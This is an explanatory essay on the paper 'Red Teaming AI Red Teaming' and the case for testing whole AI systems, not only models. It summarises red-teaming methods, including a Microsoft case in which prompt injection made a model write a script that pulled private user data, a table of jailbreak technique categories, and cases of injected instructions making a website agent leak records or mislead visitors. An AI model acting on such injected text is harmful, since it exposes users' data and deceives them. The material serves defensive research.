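# "Red Teaming AI Red Teaming": the call for systems-level AI red teaming

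## What was red teaming before AI, and what is this paper?

Red teaming is the practice of having a designated group challenge a plan or system, often by acting as its adversary, to find out how it could fail. The military used it first, and computer security specialists later adopted it. AI developers have since taken it up, and it became widely known in their field after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice narrowed when it reached AI, where red teams now mostly look for flaws in models. They say red teams should examine whole AI systems, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments.

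An AI model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model together with its software, data, tools, users, operators and surrounding procedures. In *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, a series of blog posts that accompanies the paper, Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar use the example of a department that wants an AI agent to answer routine questions on its organisation's website. (An agent is a model that can take actions through software, such as looking up an order, as well as write text.) The model writes the replies. The system would also include the customer records that the agent can search, the rule that determines which records it may open, the web page where visitors type, and the clerk who takes over when the agent gets stuck. Suppose the agent gives one customer's address to another. The model may have failed to follow an instruction to keep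 addresses private, or it may have given an ordinary answer from a record that the access rule should have blocked. A tester who types questions into the model alone, with no customer records attached, can find the first fault but not the second.

### The military tradition

Majumdar and colleagues begin their history with the Prussian army, which they say adopted the war game Kriegsspiel in 1812. They credit the game to Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, and describe blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. This account conflates two versions of the game. Georg Leopold, the father, built an early version on a huge table, and King Frederick William III sponsored it in 1812. The lieutenant was the son, Georg Heinrich, who replaced the chess-like board with accurate military maps in the early 1820s. Karl von Müffling, head of the general staff, watched a demonstration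 in 1824 and declared that it was not a mere game but training in war. Within weeks, according to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), he had obtained a royal edict that ordered a set for every regiment and regular play in winter. Military History Now's *Kriegsspiel* (2019), the popular article that Majumdar and colleagues cite, also dates the royal endorsement to 1824, which is the better date for adoption by the whole army.

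Kriegsspiel tested a plan against an opponent. Both sides wrote orders, an umpire worked out the results and sent back reports, and players whose units were out of sight of one another could not pass commands directly. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. According to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), the US military of those years popularised the method, in which a designated enemy team attacks a strategy to expose its weaknesses before a real adversary finds them.

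In both Prussia and at RAND, "red" meant the other side. Criticising one's own side's reasoning is a different job, and governments tended to organise it after a disaster. In 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat, and the Yom Kippur War followed. Israeli intelligence then set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", to argue against prevailing assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues note that the "tenth man" in the film *World War Z*, who must disagree whenever everyone else agrees, is a partly fictional version of this. The US Army went further and founded a school to teach this kind of criticism.

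The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, trained officers and some civilians to challenge assumptions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* attributes its creation in one sentence to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the next to intelligence failures in Iraq. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq are the more likely cause. Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) describes a Pentagon team that studied what had gone wrong in those wars and blamed unexamined assumptions, a habit of ignoring contrary evidence, and overconfidence after earlier victories. The article's author graduated from the school and sells red team training, so its praise of the school should carry less weight. UFMCS (2019) traces the school to the recommendations of a task force on intelligence under the Army's chief of staff.

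UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* opens with a story about a plan that fails. A leader gathers the top planners, who have similar training and experience, and they settle on what they believe the leader wants. Perhaps the most junior person in the room knew of a problem and was afraid to contradict a superior. An enemy may have contributed to the failure, but the plan could have failed without one. The handbook defines red teaming as "a flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning" and bases its training on self-awareness, resistance to groupthink, empathy with other cultures and applied critical thinking. It then gives several dozen exercises. In a premortem, a team assumes that a project has already failed and works out why. In "four ways of seeing", planners ask how each side sees itself and how it sees the other. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) illustrates "four ways of seeing"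 with the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. Planners worked out how the German leadership saw the Americans, then invented an army under General Patton opposite the Pas-de-Calais. The German defenders stayed in place even as the invasion began elsewhere.

Sources disagree about when the school opened. Oren writes that it was teaching from 2004, and Pendleton and colleagues write that it was created that year. UFMCS gives 2005 in its handbook, and U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. According to ISN's May 2006 press report, *Army pilot program graduates students*, the Army established the school in 2005 and started the pilot course in January 2006, which resolves most of the disagreement.

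The school closed in October 2021, so the blog posts' date of 2020 is also wrong. In October 2020 the school's director said that the Army would withdraw the school's $2.5 million budget from 1 October 2021. Brian McDermott, a former red team director at Marine Corps University, confirms the October 2021 closure in Air University's *Red-Teaming in Military Education*. The paper's July 2025 preprint nonetheless describes the school's teaching in the present tense. Two months later, the Army also removed the designated red team posts from its divisions, Garri Hendell writes in an essay for The Forge, *Farewell US Army's red team, long live red teaming*.

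The paper's few wrong dates matter because its argument depends on the order of events. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming's "original intent as a critical thinking exercise" was "coopted" by cybersecurity as something strictly adversarial. But the adversarial exercise came first, by well over a century. Appointed dissent is old (the Roman Catholic Church had its devil's advocate), but the school that made it the core of something called red teaming opened only in 2005. The Army never quite settled on that meaning, either. Oren complains in 2026 that the Army still confines red teams largely to intelligence work and war games, when trained members should be challenging a plan throughout its development. The broad red teaming that Majumdar and colleagues want for AI therefore has a real precedent, but it is recent, and the institution that developed it has largely given it up. Whether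 AI developers should adopt it depends on what it would catch rather than on its origins.

### The cybersecurity tradition

Majumdar and colleagues date the first computer security red teams to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in the 1980s. They place "tiger teams", groups of hired experts who did much the same work, in the 1990s, but tiger teams are older than that. *A Brief History of Penetration Testing* puts them inside the NSA and the Defense Department in the early 1970s. The US Air Force had just begun to evaluate the security of its time-shared computers, and in 1972 James P. Anderson published a report describing a structured way to do this, including attempted break-ins. Cybercrime Magazine's *Ethical Intruders* (2025) also dates tiger teams to the 1970s. One of these sources is a personal blog and the other an industry publication, so the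 exact years are less certain than the decade.

In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, an NSA red team penetrated the US defence establishment's network in four days. The exercise also revealed foreign spies who had already got in. Rich Marshall, who helped to design it, recalls in Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* that he had to persuade a series of government lawyers, up to Attorney General Janet Reno, that it would break no law and would not bring down the internet. Such permission is part of the definition of a red team used by the US standards agency NIST, which WTOP reports as a group with authority to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems.

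"Red Teaming AI Red Teaming" also places the CIA's Red Cell, a unit formed after the 2001 attacks, in the history of cybersecurity. The Red Cell has more in common with Fort Leavenworth than with cybersecurity. According to Cyber Security News, its job was to challenge the agency's own ideas and assumptions.

A full red team exercise today can combine intrusion through software, physical entry to buildings and social engineering, which means deceiving staff into giving access. People often confuse it with a penetration test, which is narrower. In a penetration test, the organisation names a target, such as the login page of its customer website, and the testers look for as many exploitable weaknesses there as they can find. A red team gets a goal, such as obtaining a copy of the customer file, and may take any route that a real attacker might take and the rules of the exercise allow. It could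 phone the help desk, posing as an employee who has forgotten a password, and work its way from that account to the database. The defenders usually don't know about the exercise, so the organisation also learns whether they notice the attack and how they respond.

Some teams practise adversary emulation, which means copying the known methods of a particular kind of attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which argues for merging AI red teams with cybersecurity ones, recommends emulating realistic adversaries under formal rules of engagement, an agreement on what the testers may do.

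Majumdar and colleagues want AI developers to learn from both military and cybersecurity red teams. They object that AI companies test only what they have already built. The Army's exercises at Fort Leavenworth are the precedent for this objection, because they test plans that nobody has yet carried out. Much of cybersecurity is open to the same objection, since its red teams attack organisations that already exist. But those teams test machines, doors and people, which makes cybersecurity the better precedent for the objection that AI tests stop at the model.

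### The authors and the versions of the paper

The paper began when Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and a director for responsible AI at the Boston Consulting Group, asked Brian Pendleton to write with him about red teaming. Pendleton is an AI security researcher and founding director of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. In a note to the first blog post, Pendleton describes what happened next. Gupta said he had gone home to India for some medical procedures, but never mentioned that he was severely ill. Pendleton had health problems too, and the work stopped. Pendleton later got back in touch, learned that Gupta had died, and asked Subhabrata Majumdar, a friend who had also known Gupta, to help finish the paper and turn its sections into blog posts.

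Majumdar's affiliations on the preprint are the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance and Vijil, a startup that helps developers build and operate AI agents. Majumdar co-founded Vijil and is its head of AI. Vijil stands to gain if customers start to worry about the agent as well as the model inside it. Majumdar therefore has a commercial interest in the preprint's argument, although the preprint recommends no Vijil product and its reasoning can be judged separately from anyone's employer.

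The history is the most thinly sourced part of the paper. The authors cite Wikipedia for RAND's simulations, the Red Cell and the Israeli unit. They cite the blog of Red Team Thinking, the training company, for the effect of the 2001 attacks, and security firms' web pages for physical and extended exercises. They had better sources available, since their reference list also includes a version of the Army school's handbook and a book-length study of red teams by M. Zenko.

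Majumdar and colleagues posted the preprint on 7 July 2025 and a revision on 30 October. The Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security (CAMLIS) met between those dates, from 22 to 24 October. The published paper is on pages 66 to 86 of volume 299 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. Its abstract refers to six recommendations, a number missing from the July abstract, although the July text already contained all six. Both abstracts divide red teaming into a macro level, for the system, and a micro level, for the model; the July text adds a meta level to coordinate them.

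The blog posts and the July preprint share most of their wording, but they differ on what AI red teams focus on. In the second post, Pendleton and colleagues complain that the teams focus narrowly on harms and neglect technical vulnerabilities. In the matching sentence of the preprint, they instead describe the teams as focusing narrowly on technical vulnerabilities. In both versions, they complain that the teams neglect the sociotechnical side, meaning people and organisations as well as technology.

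## Has AI red teaming narrowed to testing models?

Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams start work only when there is something to test, look at the model and ignore the rest of the system, consist mostly of technical staff, and neglect what computer security testers have learned over decades. Each of these four complaints could be true without the others. For example, a company might bring in doctors and lawyers but still have them test only a model.

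The paper supports these complaints only with citations. Majumdar and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic post and a news article about OpenAI for the late start, and Microsoft's report on its own red team for the focus on models. They cite a paper by Gillespie and colleagues on red teaming as a sociotechnical problem for the lack of other expertise. They cite nothing when they first assert that AI red teaming has lost touch with cybersecurity. Better evidence on that point appeared in September 2025, two months after their preprint.

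### What researchers test

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues compare which stages of an exercise are mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. They took the papers from a longer review that several of them had written for the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or cyber exploitation. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the cybersecurity papers did.

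A test of the agent that answers questions on a department's website would start with pre-engagement, in which the testers and the department agree on the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the rules of engagement. In scanning, the testers would find out which machines and services respond over the network and what software they run. In vulnerability analysis, they would work out which of those services have a weakness they could use, and in cyber exploitation they would use one, perhaps by logging in to the customer database with a password that nobody changed. The AI papers describe none of these stages. In them, the testers go straight to the model and try to make it misbehave.

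The contrast comes partly from how the papers were written. All 99 describe attacks on a model, probably because that is what makes a paper count as AI red teaming. Some of the missing stages would also be pointless in a typical experiment. A researcher who runs a downloaded model on a university computer has no client with whom to agree on rules and no network worth scanning. Journals and conferences also reward new attacks, so a researcher could not publish a paper on finding that a company forgot to update its server, though the finding might be very useful to the company's own red team. The comparison is therefore good evidence about research but weak evidence about what companies do.

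A summary of the Software Engineering Institute's review gives more detail, but it needs caution. According to Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct attacks through prompts. About 5% examined the databases from which a model retrieves documents, 1% examined training data, and none examined the infrastructure on which models run. Only eight papers reported telling the developer about a flaw through responsible disclosure. Adversa AI is a vendor in this field, and its summary is careless with numbers: it also puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85%, although 93 out of 99 is 94%. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its training should make it refuse.)

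An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), found a rather different problem. People used "red teaming" for too many different things and did not agree on what a test should cover or how to judge its success. The survey examined 104 papers and six exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. Three of its five authors also worked on *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so the two surveys are not independent. Some teams were made up of hand-picked experts, some of paid crowd workers or visitors to an event, and some of other language models. The choice of team affected the results. Crowd workers, who had 30 to 50 minutes for each task, kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce.

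This is compatible with what Majumdar and colleagues say, because most of the different activities were ways of getting bad output from a model. Feffer and colleagues classify 69 of the 104 papers as dealing only with "dissentive risks", which are outputs such as hate speech, where people disagree about the definition and the danger. Another 19 dealt only with risks that everybody recognises, such as leaks of private information. Feffer and colleagues also warn that companies do not disclose all their methods.

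Other work has come closer to the diagnosis in "Red Teaming AI Red Teaming". *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that a focus on prompts abandons part of what red teaming meant in cybersecurity. It compares prompt hacking to stress testing and adds that the narrow definition leaves out AI systems that are not language models. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a 2025 survey of 129 papers, concentrates on prompt attacks but notes that earlier surveys often overlooked the safety of applications built on language models.

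### What companies test

By 2023, the large AI companies had a broad written definition of red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *What is Red Teaming?* describes a search for flaws across the full system, "including data, infrastructure, applications - not just model outputs alone". It then gives an example from each of the four companies, but the examples are not all as broad as the definition.

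Microsoft's example fits the definition best. In October 2022 the company learned of OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, and gathered more than 20 specialists in law, policy, security, engineering and other fields. They tested the raw model in the first round. In the second, while Bing Chat was being developed, more than 50 specialists tested the application with its safeguards in place. They worked in weekly rounds and passed the results to the people working on fixes. Microsoft concluded that it had to test both the model and the application, because many risks depend on the application. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to 41 outside experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, education, law and healthcare. The complaint about technical staff therefore does not fit either exercise.

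The other two companies tested models. Google DeepMind used one language model to write questions that would provoke offensive answers from another, Gopher. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The experts worked through a special interface without the monitoring that protects the public version. That is a sensible way to learn what the model knows, but it can't show whether a real user would have got the same help.

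Microsoft later published a much larger record. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown:

| Type of product | Share of products tested |
|---|---|
| Apps and features | 45% |
| Models | 24% |
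| Plugins | 16% |
| Copilots (AI assistants) | 15% |

About three quarters of the products were therefore systems with a model inside them. One was a video-processing application that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. The testers scanned the services behind the application, then uploaded a malicious version of the playlist file that tells a video player where to fetch its material. Such a file could trick the old software into sending requests to internal resources that outsiders were not allowed to reach. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. Microsoft installed a newer version of FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

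Another operation needed both kinds of skill. The testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) to get the model to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

"Red Teaming AI Red Teaming" cites the report by Bullwinkel and colleagues to show that many current approaches focus too narrowly on models. The report does warn against testing only models, but the work it describes is the best counterexample to the complaint, if an imperfect one. Its percentages count products, so they don't show how much of the time spent testing an app went to the model inside. In four of the report's five case studies, the weakness listed is poor safety training or bias in the model, and in the fifth it is the FFmpeg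 flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate lessons, however, not as a representative sample.

AI red teaming did not start out broader at Microsoft, although the word "narrow" also implies that it did. The AI red team the company set up in 2018 concentrated at first on conventional security flaws and on ways to fool older machine learning models. Offensive or dangerous content, agents and AI assistants became larger parts of its work later.

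More recent work shows that AI red teaming still leans strongly towards testing models. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) presents an AI agent that runs red team tests. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses attacks, writes the code, runs it and grades the answers. Dheekonda had also worked on Microsoft's report. All three authors work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool.

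Dheekonda and colleagues demonstrated the tool on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, with 68 goals that involved harmful content or bias. The agent made model testing much faster, carrying out 674 attacks in about three hours. The paper gives a success rate of 85%, which matches its 573 "findings" divided by the number of attacks, but 152 of those findings were of low severity. The model complied fully in 401 cases, or 59.5%. It had no customer records, tools or users. They say that the tool can also attack an agent's tools, the messages between agents and the software supply chain, but they did not try any of these in the case study.

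One vendor's demonstration isn't enough to show how red teaming was practised over a whole year, and some work has a broader scope. In March 2026, the Software Engineering Institute's *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI* presented war games as a way to analyse the security of entire systems that contain AI. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has a guide to red teaming generative AI. According to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, the guide covers models, deployment pipelines and their interactions with the wider system, though its recommendations aren't evidence of what testers do.

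The complaint that red teaming has narrowed to testing models therefore applies to most published research, but much less to Microsoft. The complaint about timing is the least disputed. Microsoft's specialists started work on GPT-4 before Bing Chat was mature, but they already had a working model. None of these accounts describes a red team asking whether the company should build the product at all.

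### Critics or attackers?

Majumdar and colleagues blame cybersecurity for turning red teaming into a purely adversarial exercise, yet they urge AI red teams to "embrace cybersecurity's decades of experience". These positions are consistent if they want AI red teams to adopt cybersecurity's procedures without its adversarial attitude. The procedures they mention are continuous monitoring, automated testing, incident response and the use of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A team can do the first three without imagining an enemy. ATT&CK is harder to separate from the attitude, because a team working through it is already thinking like an attacker.

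More awkwardly, Pendleton and colleagues wrote in the second blog post that AI red teams focus on harms, but in the preprint they wrote that the teams focus on technical vulnerabilities. The difference matters for hiring, because teams that focus on harms should add security engineers, while teams that focus on technical vulnerabilities should add ethicists, lawyers and people who know the users. The evidence fits the blog post better. Most of the papers in the 2024 survey concern offensive or otherwise disputed content, and so do many of Dreadnode's 68 goals. AI red teams use technical methods to look for harmful output and give less attention to ordinary software flaws. The preprint's description is accurate only if being able to get hate speech from a model counts as a technical vulnerability.

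*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* disagree about what a red team is for. In the first, Majumdar and colleagues want a collaborative exercise in which people from different departments ask what they did, or failed to do, that could make the product fail, rather than a contest to break things. In the second, Sinha and colleagues treat imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming. They say a team should begin with an explicit threat model, based on evidence about real attackers, that states who might attack or misuse a system, what they want, what they can do and what harm would follow. The team should then start with the weaknesses that are both likely to be attacked and could lead to serious harm.

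The two approaches would find different problems in the website agent. A team that imitates a thief who wants home addresses would look for the easiest way to get them, which might be a phone call to the clerk. It would have no reason to notice that the agent gives honest visitors an outdated application deadline, because no attacker gains from that. A group of critics from around the department might well notice the error. But it might also list fifty worries with no way to tell which ones matter, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not deal with every risk on such a list.

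Microsoft's red team emulates adversaries but also tests for harms that arise in ordinary use. Its scheme for describing a test includes an "actor", who may be an attacker or an ordinary user with no bad intentions. In one case study, the testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without giving a gender, then recorded which genders it chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident than when an attacker has worked to obtain it. Adversary emulation alone would miss these cases. The testers still had a specific person in mind and a specific harm to look for, and systems-level red teaming should above all adopt this practice.

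### Do security methods work on AI?

Some specialists think AI is too different from ordinary software for existing security teams to take over AI red teaming. They want separate teams, centres for handling reports of AI flaws, and reward schemes for people who find them. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, a post originally from the AI security company TrojAI, calls retrofitting existing security teams "inadequate and potentially dangerous". TrojAI has an interest in that conclusion. The dedicated teams it recommends also include security professionals with AI expertise, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the post's language suggests.

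Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it, so a team that can test only one of the two will fail to imitate them. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. The right controls, however, can make a secure system out of insecure parts. For example, if the website agent can open only the records of the customer who has logged in, a jailbreak will not get it to reveal anyone else's address.

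They acknowledge the differences. AI models fail in unexpected ways, often for reasons that are hard to discover, and many of their flaws have no known fix. Researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress on a defence. But security specialists have dealt with unfixable flaws before. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic across the internet is insecure and too entrenched to replace. In such cases the industry blocks known attacks, adds layers of defence and tries to make attacks harder.

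This is a good argument for putting both kinds of expertise on one team, but a less convincing one that the security field's methods will work on a model's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who have tried those methods, point out that testers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would do so again, why it did, or whether everyone would agree that the answer is harmful. In the test with secretaries and bosses, Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

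The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) holds that software testing methods carry over to AI. Its *AI Red Teaming* (2024) treats red teaming as one part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a family of methods for checking that a system works as intended. Engineers have used TEVV on software for more than four decades, and CISA tells AI evaluators to avoid "reinventing the wheel".

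Majumdar and colleagues also rely on security practices transferring to AI, but concede in their conclusion that this "may not hold", because AI systems behave probabilistically and operate among people and institutions. They don't say which practices they doubt. Some should carry over almost unchanged, since a team can agree on rules beforehand, write a threat model and check for outdated software whatever the model does. Confirming a repair is harder with an AI model. After the FFmpeg update, a tester could upload the same file again and see whether the attack still worked. But if a model refuses a prompt that it answered yesterday, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may still answer if the tester tries again.

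## What would it mean to red team a whole AI system?

Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system. Majumdar and colleagues want it to begin before anyone has built anything, so it needs methods that work on a plan. In their fourth blog post, Pendleton and colleagues take two such methods, the premortem and the "five whys", from the Army school's handbook. They again use the department's website agent as their example.

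### Two ways to question a plan

In a premortem, the group goes through the whole plan and assumes that the finished system has failed. Each person first works alone, writing down how it failed, why, and how the failure harmed the organisation. The group then discusses the answers one by one. If several people had the same idea, the group marks it for longer discussion. If only one person had it, the others give their own view, consider that person's expertise and decide how much the idea matters. Before the project starts, the group ranks the problems by priority. For the website agent, a clerk might write that it gave out last year's application deadline, and a security specialist might write that it gave out a customer's address.

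Treating lone ideas this way is risky, because a premortem is partly meant to bring out what only one person knows. *The premortem*, a review of research on the method, retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, whose work the Army school drew on. A team was writing software for planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. UFMCS protects such people by forbidding participants to judge any idea, even with an eye roll, while the group is collecting them. It also assigns each problem to someone who must change the plan, a step that Pendleton and colleagues leave out.

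The evidence that premortems work is thin. In a 1989 experiment described in *The premortem*, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened, but the researchers didn't check whether the reasons were any good. In a 2016 experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers planned a new torpedo fuse in small teams. An expert panel judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams had.

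*Improving Planning* reports mixed results for premortems. Teams of Army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem instead of the standard military method. In a second experiment, 72 people evaluated a plan with either a premortem or a worst-case method, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions they produced. A premortem is probably better than an ordinary planning meeting, but other ways of making people think about failure may work just as well.

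The Toyota executive Taiichi Ohno developed the five whys to trace a fault to its cause. In Toyota's own example, a robot stops because a fuse has blown, and four more questions lead to an oil pump without a filter. Pendleton and colleagues use the method to examine the purpose of a plan. One person states the plan, and the others each ask "why?" five times from the point of view of their own job. For the website agent, they give only each person's first question. Someone from finance asks why the department should spend money on this instead of another product, someone from legal asks why it should risk a catastrophic wrong answer, and someone from security asks why it wants to add such a product to its system.

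Further finance questions might show that the department wants to spend the money because its clerks are overloaded with phone calls about deadlines. Visitors call because they can't find the deadlines on the website, where each office publishes its own on a separate page. Nobody has the job of keeping a single list. An AI agent would not fix the scattered deadlines, and it might repeat whichever date it found first.

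### The seven stages

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question a system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They pose questions for the first two stages and list hazards for the other five, so the questions given here for those five are paraphrases. Their website example covers only planning and one concern about private data, so the details about the agent's later stages are illustrations added here.

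At inception, the team challenges the reason for the project by asking, "Is AI actually necessary to solve this problem?" The five whys may already have suggested that it isn't. The team also has the planners write down what the system must never do, such as reveal another person's details or promise a refund. It should consider how the project could succeed technically and still do harm. For example, the agent might answer every question correctly while the department closes the phone line that some customers depend on.

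Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also want people to have a say this early. After conducting 26 interviews and observing three public red-teaming events, they object that such events let the public judge only systems that companies have already built. Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which produced the report with the research institute Data & Society, so the report isn't independent support for "Red Teaming AI Red Teaming".

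The design stage concerns how the parts will fit together, how people will use them and how staff will keep control. The team should ask what happens when the system operates outside its intended limits. For example, a visitor with a disputed bill needs the clerk, so somebody has to decide what the agent does after the clerk goes home at five. The team should also ask whether the agent needs customer records at all, since it can answer questions about opening hours without them.

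The team looks at where the data comes from, who can change it and who can see it. It might ask whose questions are missing, because developers who tune the agent on old emails to the department will learn little about people who always phoned. An attacker could also plant false information in a page that the agent reads. Combining data that seems harmless can reveal private information. For example, a list of appointments without names and a list of customers by town might together show who is coming in on Tuesday.

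During development, the team examines the code, the model's training, third-party software and every connection to older systems. It checks whether someone could tamper with a software library and change the agent without the department noticing. A hurried programmer could do similar damage by giving the test version full access to the customer database and forgetting to revoke it before launch.

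Deployment brings real visitors and traffic. A red team can ask what people will see if the model stops responding on the last day for applications. A page with the deadlines and a phone number would be tolerable. Majumdar and colleagues say the team should examine the deployment infrastructure during inception and development, so the work they list under a stage isn't always meant to happen during that stage.

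At the maintenance stage, the team asks whether anyone would notice if the answers slowly got worse. Suppose the department raises a fee and the agent keeps quoting the old one. The replies still arrive quickly and the website stays up, so the usual technical measurements look normal. Monitoring can also fail by producing so many false alarms that staff stop reading them.

When the department retires the agent, the red team asks who still depends on it and where copies of its data remain. Another office's web page may still send visitors to it. Old conversations containing addresses may survive in backups, and the clerk who knew its usual mistakes may have left. Deleting the conversations would protect people's privacy, but the builders of the next agent could learn from some of them what this one got wrong.

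### Testing the model inside

Micro-level red teaming has three goals in the preprint: to find the limits of what the model can do, to generate edge cases that reveal unexpected abilities or weaknesses, and to discover risks before they appear in real use. For methods, Majumdar and colleagues borrow a taxonomy of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025).

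Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, about how and why they made language models misbehave. They first approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. Participants included people who worked for Microsoft or Google, an artist, and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers asked them to demonstrate an attack during the video call, then labelled passages in 1,603 minutes of recordings and grouped the labels to build a theory of the activity. They chose the name "red teaming" only after the analysis, and just four participants had used the term.

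The techniques fall into five categories:

| Category | What the tester changes | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The form of the prompt | Encoding the request so that it no longer looks like English |
| Rhetoric | The way of persuading | Starting with a small request and asking for a little more each time |
| Possible worlds | The rules of an imagined setting | Having the model imitate a computer on which anything works |
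| Fictionalizing | The genre or the role | Asking for forbidden instructions as a poem |
| Stratagems | The way of operating the model | Regenerating the answer until a different one appears |

Majumdar and colleagues are too generous in presenting the study by Inie and colleagues as a summary of "best practices". Inie and colleagues recorded what people did, mostly in their own time, and say that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. The participants wanted to play games with the model, make content to share online, or discover risks, and only discovering risks is among the preprint's three goals. The third blog post by Pendleton and colleagues listed "generating content" as the second goal, but the preprint changed this to generating edge cases.

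The five categories may still help a tester who has run out of ideas, since Inie and colleagues expect strategies to outlast particular techniques. But the interviews were about people typing prompts to a model, so they offer little help with testing an agent that can look up records or send messages. Pendleton and colleagues recommend several testing programs but acknowledge that most are for language models, so a team testing an agent must still design its own tests with people who know what harm the agent could do.

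### How each level informs the other

In the fourth blog post, the planners worry that the website agent might reveal customers' private information to the public. They pass this concern to a technical team, which tests the model and the system around it. If the leak is possible, the team works with the model's security staff to make it less likely. The preprint adds that the testers should also report their findings to the planners, who should then reassess the risks.

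A calculation shows why the planners need those findings. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent reveal customer records, and each attempt has the same probability *p* of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once and can expect about ten successes. If better training cuts the success rate to 0.01% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts falls to about 5%, but it rises above 99% after 50,000 attempts. Real attempts aren't quite independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which helps them, and a website may block someone who keeps trying.

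Now suppose the planners respond by giving the agent no access to customer records. A successful injection then can't expose those records through the agent, whatever the value of *p* and however many times the attacker tries. Work on the model had only made such exposure rarer.

The model's resistance to attack still matters for other harms. An injected instruction could make the agent give visitors a false deadline or send them to a fraudulent website, and a drop in the attack success rate from 2% to 0.01% makes this 200 times less likely on each attempt. Resistance also matters if the agent has to open records to do its job, for example to tell customers the status of their applications. Even if the agent can open only the logged-in customer's record, an instruction hidden in a page it reads while helping that customer might make it send the customer's details to an outside address, if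 it can send data there. The planners would have to consider what the agent can send as well as what it can read, and the testers would have to try this attack too.

It is also much harder to show that *p* is as low as 0.01% than to check that an agent has no permission to open a database. A model that failed 0.6% of the time would still get through 500 independent attempts without a failure about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a general limit of this kind: below a certain rate of harm, which depends on the size of the test and the standard of evidence, no benchmark of practical size can show that a model is safe. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude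 too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

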